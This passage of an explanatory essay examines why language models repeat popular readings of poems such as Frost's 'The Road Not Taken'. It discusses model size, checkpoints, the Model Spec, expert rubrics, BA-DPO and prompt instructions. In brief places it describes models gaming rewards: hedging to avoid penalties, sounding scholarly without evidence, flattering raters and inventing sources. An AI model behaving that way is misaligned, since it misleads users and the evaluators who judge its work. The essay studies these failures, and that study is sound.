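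Foster and colleagues compared parameter count with average score across all 17 models and found a moderate correlation (*r* = 0.56, *p* = 0.019). They had to estimate the sizes of the three proprietary models, and their paper doesn't give the estimates. Those models also had the three highest scores, so assigning them large sizes would make a positive correlation much more likely.

When the researchers removed the three proprietary models, none of the correlations they displayed was statistically significant. Size may still have an effect, because with 14 models a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant, and the test could easily miss a moderate one. The 14 also included both base models, which have had no post-training. One of them has 671 billion parameters and scored close to zero, which lowers the correlation regardless of how size affects tuned models.

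The paper's abstract reports no significant association between parameter count and "partial-credit performance". This is easy to misread, because the term refers to the number of answers that scored 1 out of 2. That number is a poor measure of quality, since a better model turns some zeros into ones and some ones into twos. For example, a model could go from 100 zeros, 80 ones and 56 twos to 60 zeros, 80 ones and 96 twos, a large improvement that leaves the number of partial-credit answers unchanged.

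Foster and colleagues separately scored each skill a question tested. On skills tested by questions about literature and other texts, the proprietary models received full credit 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for the open tuned models. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this gap comes from model size and how much from better training text or more careful tuning.

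All 17 models, from Llama's 3-billion-parameter version to Claude Fable 5, got zero from the specialists on 11 questions, including the one about the chatbot version of Hamlet's soliloquy. Two of these results did not hold when the questions were reworded, as Sol gave the answers average scores of 36 and 47 percent. The Hamlet result did hold, with Sol giving zero to 168 of 170 answers.

A strong prior might be partly responsible, because the models know the original speech so well. But knowing the original can also help. Another question quotes a passage from Kant with the word "genome" added, and a model has to know something about Kant or his century to spot the anachronism. The average score on that question was 50 percent. The Hamlet question required more than spotting the change, and the models may have learned from few examples of criticism that explains a parody.

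### What is true and what sounds true

A popular reading often sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether base models distinguish what is true from what sounds true as they train. (Jiaxin Wen also led the disputed study of RLHF and misleading answers.) They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from two open families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

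The researchers first showed the model easy claims labeled true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). The model could match these labels by judging either whether a claim was true or whether it sounded true, because the true claims also sounded true. The researchers then tested the model on claims where the two rules give different answers, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds false, and "Frogs are reptiles", which is false but sounds plausible to many people.

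During training, the models switched back and forth between the two rules, sometimes suddenly, rather than steadily improving, while their scores on ordinary tests remained stable. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and found it in several other tests. In the most dramatic example, an arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The answers in the test's examples ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the failing checkpoint continued the sequence instead of doing the sum.

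Frost's poem would fit this test well. "The two roads in 'The Road Not Taken' are about equally worn" is true but will surprise many readers, while "The speaker takes a road that few people have used" sounds true because it is close to the wording of the last stanza. Wen and colleagues included no claims about literature, but their result suggests that two checkpoints of one base model might give different answers about such a pair without either having lost information about the poem.

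When trained on the same amount of text, larger models followed the tempting wrong pattern less often, although they still had sudden lapses, particularly on harder tasks. But a larger model also uses more compute for each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a 32-billion-parameter model uses about as much on 1 trillion tokens as a 7-billion-parameter model uses on 4.6 trillion. At equal compute, the larger models had no advantage. More parameters therefore seem to help a model learn more from a given amount of text, but a smaller model may do just as well with the same compute if it is trained on more text.

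The point at which pretraining stops can also affect how a model performs after post-training. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one taken after 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one taken after 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same post-training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3 percent on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8 percent. They picked these checkpoints because they differed, so the gap isn't typical. Still, someone comparing one small model with one large model could mistake an unlucky stopping point for an effect of size.

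### Separating size from post-training

The largest models tend to be the flagship products of well-funded companies, which also give them the most post-training. The GPT models in the *Nature* study, for example, range from a base model with 350 million parameters to GPT-4, which went through RLHF and extra safety training. If GPT-4 gives a better account of Frost than the base model, its size, its tuning or both could be responsible.

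The simplest way to separate the effects of size and tuning is to test a small and a large model from one family, each before and after tuning. This table gives invented rates at which the four versions correct the popular reading.

| Version | Small model (%) | Large model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 20 |
| Tuned | 30 | 60 |

The small base model and the large tuned one differ by 50 points, but comparing only those two doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from tuning. Comparing all four versions shows that size adds 10 points before tuning and 30 after it, while tuning adds 20 points to the small model and 40 to the large one. Size alone and tuning alone therefore account for 30 of the 50 points. The other 20 come from combining them, which is what we would expect if the large model knew more scholarship and tuning taught it to use that knowledge.

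LALA's results can fill in a rough version of this table. By the specialists' scores, post-training raised Ministral, with 14 billion parameters, by 32.4 points and DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion, by 37.8. The two models were 0.2 points apart before tuning and 5.6 points apart after it. Each gain has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap after tuning could be chance. It could also come from differences in training text and tuning, since different companies made the two models. And a base model that scores almost nothing can't show whether being larger helps, which is another reason to give base models a few worked examples first.

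A proper experiment would use several model sizes from one family, all trained on the same text and tuned on the same data, and would save a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Researchers would test a few neighboring checkpoints at each size to guard against mode-hopping. They would also need a second comparison with equal training compute across sizes, to separate the effect of more parameters from that of more training. OLMo3's open data and checkpoints make it a reasonable place to start, though its two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

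A fair test of size would also include poems whose popular reading only a few scholarly articles dispute, because even a small model may know the correction for Frost's poem. If a larger model's main advantage is that it can retain more rare scholarship, size should matter much more for these poems than for Frost's. If larger models only imitate common text more closely, they should repeat the popular reading of these poems more often than small models do, at least before tuning.

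## Ways of training and instructing models toward scholarly readings

A developer who wants a model to correct the popular reading of "The Road Not Taken" can change the written rules for its behavior, how people judge its answers, the calculation that turns those judgments into a training signal, or the instructions it receives with each question. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but not on readings of literature. The closest experiment concerned Christian doctrine and pastoral advice, and the others used made-up stories, survey answers, signatures and reply length.

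### Written rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its equivalent for Claude a constitution. A developer can give such a document to the people who write example answers, to raters or to a model judge, so its wording can influence several stages of training.

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both of which a user can override, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) also lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes.

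For question C, about James's ghosts, these rules work well together. An objective answer gives the case for real ghosts and the case for imaginary ones, and expresses uncertainty because critics are uncertain. For question B, the rules can conflict. An objective answer says that Ezekiel describes God's throne-chariot, but a model that treats the spaceship theory as one end of a spectrum of opinion may present it as equally credible. The rule about perspectives seems better suited to people who ask for a particular view. OpenAI quotes a line from the Spec that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which would cover an essay defending von Däniken for someone who wants one. An answer about Frost's poem needs to be certain that the two roads are equally worn and uncertain about Frost's attitude to his speaker.

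OpenAI's reason for staying neutral is also mainly about values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair worry about moral questions such as abortion, but it doesn't apply to factual questions such as whether Ezekiel 1:28 mentions the glory of God.

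OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since August. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to literature because students often build the popular reading into the question, as in "Why does Frost want us to take the harder road?" LALA's question about Othello's jealous suspicions is built the same way. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, describes a larger revision on October 29 that organized the Spec around five values. Two of them, honesty and human agency, could lead to different answers about Frost. Honesty is a reason to tell the student that the poem describes the two roads as about equally worn, but a model could take respect for agency as a reason to say that the poem means whatever it means to the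 student.

These documents record what a company wants, but its models may behave differently. OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts and had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Spec. OpenAI cautioned that such models don't follow rules perfectly, that the Spec leaves a lot open, and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A judge model trained to prefer familiar answers could therefore favor the popular reading of Frost even while applying a rule about objectivity. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check for such problems by comparing a developer's specification with its models' answers and with their verdicts as judges. Researchers could use the same method with question B to test whether a model that presents the spaceship as an equal theory also approves that answer as a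 judge.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rater who compares two answers about Frost records only which one they prefer. With a rubric, an expert first lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A person or a model then checks new answers against the list, and training uses the total as the reward. The expert has to think about each question only once, and checking an answer against the list is easier than deciding which of two answers is better overall. This rubric for question A is invented.

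| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the popular reading as the one most people know | 2 |
| Quotes or accurately describes the lines about equal wear | 3 |
| Connects those lines with what the speaker expects to say "ages and ages hence" | 2 |
| Explains how specialists regard each reading it mentions | 3 |
| Invents a quotation, a critic or a fact about Frost | −4 |
| Gives a fringe reading, such as Graves's army theory, equal support | −4 |

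The invented answer given earlier that corrects the popular reading of Frost would earn 7 of the 10 points, because it does everything except explain what specialists think. The answer that repeats the popular reading and the generic hedge would each earn 0, and the false balance would earn −4.

Those scores can favor a safe hedge over a full answer, in which the model might invent something. If a successful attempt earns 7 points and a failed one loses 4, attempting an answer scores better on average than hedging only when the model succeeds more than 36 percent of the time. Most current models could probably reach that rate for Frost, but perhaps not for an obscure poem, so training on many obscure poems might teach them to hedge. The rubric could reduce this risk by giving a few points to a model that admits it doesn't know the poem and asks to see the text.

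*From annotation to reasoning*, a September 2026 proposal by a computer scientist and two literary scholars in Copenhagen, suggests developing assignments and criteria with literary scholars. Evaluators would separately judge whether an answer contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects its evidence to its interpretation, and how plausible they find that interpretation. A scholar who thinks the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real could then give high marks to a good argument that the governess imagines them.

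One of the proposal's examples comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The elderly Madam Bæk arrives in Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". A reader could connect the biblical image with her failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in imagining her inspect heaven as practically as she inspects the city. These readings can both be right, so under the proposal experts would grade each one separately instead of dividing 100 percent between them.

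One objection is that experts also follow schools and fashions. A rubric written at the height of Wilson's influence might have given points for mentioning the governess's sexual repression, and a model trained on it would still be repeating 1930s Freudianism. The proposal acknowledges that scholarly communities can exclude voices and mistake their own assumptions for common sense, so it treats scholarly consensus as a provisional reference point. It keeps each expert's scores and reasons instead of averaging them, records who the experts are, and lets people challenge the criteria as well as the models' answers.

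Separating evidence from plausibility is probably the best of these protections. Giving points for noticing that the housekeeper recognizes Quint would have made sense in 1934 and still does, whichever theory is in fashion. But schools of criticism disagree about what counts as evidence. Frost's complaint to Edward Thomas about the solemn students matters to a biographical critic but not to one who thinks an author's intentions don't determine what a poem means. A rubric can't be neutral about this, but it can give most of its points for citing lines in the poem, which both critics accept as evidence.

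Feedback on a whole essay gives a model little information about which step went wrong. Comments on particular claims take more of an expert's time, so the proposal recommends testing whether they work better. It also warns that a model can learn to sound as cautious as a scholar while still making unsupported claims. "Recent criticism has complicated the individualist reading" (an invented example) sounds learned but doesn't mention any line of Frost. A model can also learn to drop a good reading whenever someone objects, so evaluators should give it bad objections as well as good ones. The proposal contains no experiments, and nobody yet knows how well this training would carry over to books the experts never discussed.

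### Correcting for a bias that raters share

Expert time is expensive, so developers will probably keep using ordinary raters for most answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a bias in their ratings and keep it out of the model, by modifying DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of answers.

The developer first names an attribute that raters may like too much, such as length. Write *d* = 1 for an answer that has it and *d* = 0 for one that doesn't, let *r* be the answer's quality, and let θ (theta) be the strength of the rater's bias. The Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that the rater chooses answer 1 over answer 2 then gains a bias term:

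1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *r*₁ − *r*₂ + θ(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

If both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the bias term disappears and the choice reflects quality alone. Pairs in which only one answer has the attribute show how much the attribute itself influences raters. If the two answers in such a pair are equally good and θ is 1, raters will choose the one with the attribute about 73 percent of the time. Ordinary DPO treats those votes as evidence of quality and trains the model to produce the attribute more often, while BA-DPO can attribute them to bias.

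Training also gives less weight to votes that the bias already explains, so they change the model less. In this example, before the model has formed a preference of its own, a vote for the answer with the attribute has a weight of 0.27, and a vote against the bias has a weight of 0.73. In DPO, both would have a weight of 0.5.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on biases they had added themselves. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favored certain names. They also used MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 people made 30,847 judgments. The table gives results for the simplest version of BA-DPO, which estimates a single bias for all raters. "Before" refers to the model after instruction tuning but before any preference tuning.

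| What the model produces | Model | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name in signature (%) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Woman's name in signature (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 96.7 | 49.2 |
| Average length (tokens) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Average length (tokens) | Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO caused, across both kinds of planted bias and both models. It removed about half of the length that DPO added. That may be the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better and the smaller model then predicted real raters' choices almost equally well whether or not the two answers differed much in length. DPO barely changed how often the models used formatting such as headings and bold type, but it made them better at predicting raters' choices when only one answer had formatting.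 BA-DPO removed that difference in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one.

Ferrara and colleagues didn't test familiarity, let alone familiar interpretations. In principle, a developer could declare "gives the popular reading without qualification" as the attribute and have a program detect it. But if we raise every rater's bias toward the attribute by 0.5 and lower the quality of every answer that has it by 0.5, the predicted choices stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether raters choose the popular reading of Frost because they know it from posters or because it is the better reading.

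By default, BA-DPO resolves this by keeping the attribute about as common as it was before preference tuning. A model that gave the popular reading 60 percent of the time would continue to do so, unless the answers also differed in quality in other ways. This prevents the magnification described earlier but doesn't correct the bias the model already had. A developer can instead set a target rate, but someone has to choose it for each text because some popular readings are right. For example, a model should keep reading *Othello* as a play about jealousy. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small number of judgments by raters known to be unbiased. For poems, a few critics might provide these judgments, which would take less of their time than rating every answer.

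Removing one bias can also strengthen another. An older length correction, used at its published strength, cut one model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share of answers with formatting to 70 percent, compared with 62 percent under DPO. If training no longer rewarded the popular reading, raters' preference for flattery or vagueness might have more effect, unless the developer had declared those biases too.

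### Keeping the range of the base model

Some methods try to preserve the variety of a base model's answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it well. They label passages in the original training text with short tags for things like topic, place and characters, so the base model learns to produce tags before text. The instruction-tuning examples also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns how to answer given a set of tags, without learning which tags are most common in the examples. When someone makes a request, the model generates tags first and then an answer to fit them.

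Springer and colleagues trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They scored how widely the stories varied in genre, setting, main character and five other features. The largest base model scored 8.56. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the version trained with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85 percent of the loss. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with tags (62.3 percent) as without (62.4 percent). Most of the benefit disappeared when the models skipped the tags in their answers, or when the researchers introduced tags only at the tuning stage, so a company can't get the full benefit by adding tags to a model it has already trained.

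Springer and colleagues also measured existing Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The researchers think a larger model matches its tuning examples more closely, including their narrow range. If the same happens with interpretations, a large tuned model may have learned more readings of *The Turn of the Screw* than a small one but offer fewer.

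Tagging answers by interpretation could keep them varied but wouldn't necessarily make them more scholarly, because it would preserve the base model's proportions, including any lead that the popular reading of Frost has in the training text. Tags for the type of source might be more useful. A developer could choose a tag for literary criticism whenever a student asks about a poem, which might draw on the scholarly setting that a large model could have learned. Nobody appears to have tried this.

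Developers can also choose training examples that cover the range of readings they want. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures how often two answers to the same question match. If critics were evenly divided about the ghosts, two randomly chosen critics would agree half the time, while a model that always called the ghosts real would give matching answers every time, twice the critics' rate. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four tuned models tested gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After further training on enough real survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. Training on a collection of critics' answers should have the same effect. For disputed texts, though, each example answer should contain both readings, since a student may ask only once.

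### Instructions at the time of use

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, because they require no training. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested them with FMG-Bench, a set of 120 scenarios about Christian belief and pastoral care. Fourteen models answered under four settings. One had no special instructions. The guided setting included instructions to explain the reasoning, cite only supportable sources, respect the user's choices and recommend human help when someone might be in danger. Another setting added the user's own tradition, such as Baptist or Catholic, and the last also included an instruction to bring out real disagreements between Christians. Three model judges scored the 8,792 responses from 0 to 100.

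The benchmark is useful here because its standard of balance varies with the type of question. It distinguishes core doctrines such as the Trinity, serious disputes between churches such as infant baptism, minor matters such as the details of the end times, and pastoral situations.

| Type of question | No instructions | Guided | Guided, with tradition and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core doctrine | 84.5 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
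| Disputes between churches | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Minor matters | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral situations | 85.7 | 92.3 | 88.6 |
| All responses | 87.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 |

The guided instructions raised the average by 3.96 points, and every model improved. The largest gain was in recommending human help when appropriate, which has little to do with interpreting texts. The gain was 2.6 points on disputes between churches and 1.6 points on minor matters.

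FMG-Bench deducts points when a model invents a consensus, blurs a real disagreement or sounds too certain. However polished it is, an answer can score at most 84 if it overstates its certainty on a minor matter, 74 if it misrepresents a church's position in a dispute, and 49 if it denies a core doctrine. The judges also flag unhelpfully general answers, including generic hedges. This was the most common failure they recorded when models had no instructions, with 62 cases in 2,198 responses.

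Asking for comparison lowered scores on core doctrine almost to where they had been without instructions. Even on disputes between churches, scores were slightly lower than in the guided setting. The judges also found 54 claims about sources that the models had made up, the most common failure in the comparison setting. A student who asks a model for the critics on each side of a question should check that those critics exist.

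The size of these gains is doubtful, because models did all the grading and the guided instructions included some of the same things the judges rewarded. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different churches and rescore 30 of the scenarios. The simulated reviewers scored answers lower than the judges had, by 6.5 points for answers without instructions, 9.0 for guided answers and 12.3 for answers given under instructions to compare perspectives. If those differences held across the whole benchmark, the guided gain would shrink to about 1.5 points, and answers given under the comparison instructions would score about 4 points below those without instructions. Chao regards the simulated panel as preliminary and no substitute for human reviewers.

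Like The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, FMG-Bench uses creeds to decide what counts as certain. A benchmark for literature would have to use evidence and agreement among specialists instead. It would put Ezekiel's throne-chariot in the category for core doctrines, James's ghosts in the one for disputes between churches, and the meaning of Ezekiel's "thirtieth year" in the one for minor matters. Frost's poem would need two categories, because specialists largely reject reading it as a simple celebration of individualism but still disagree about how much of it is a joke.

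An instruction based on this idea might read: "First decide whether specialists agree. If they do, give their reading and the lines that support it. If they don't, give the main readings and the best evidence for each. Say so when a well-known reading has little support." With this instruction, unlike a request for several interpretations with probabilities, the model doesn't have to give alternatives when there are no serious ones.

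It still relies on the model to identify and understand disputed texts, and LALA's literary results give little reason to trust models to do either. Supplying the text and some criticism would help, but *From annotation to reasoning* points out that a retrieved source can also make a weak claim look well documented. Researchers could test which happens by asking the same questions with no added material, with the text alone, and with the text and criticism, then having specialists check whether each cited passage supports the claim attached to it.
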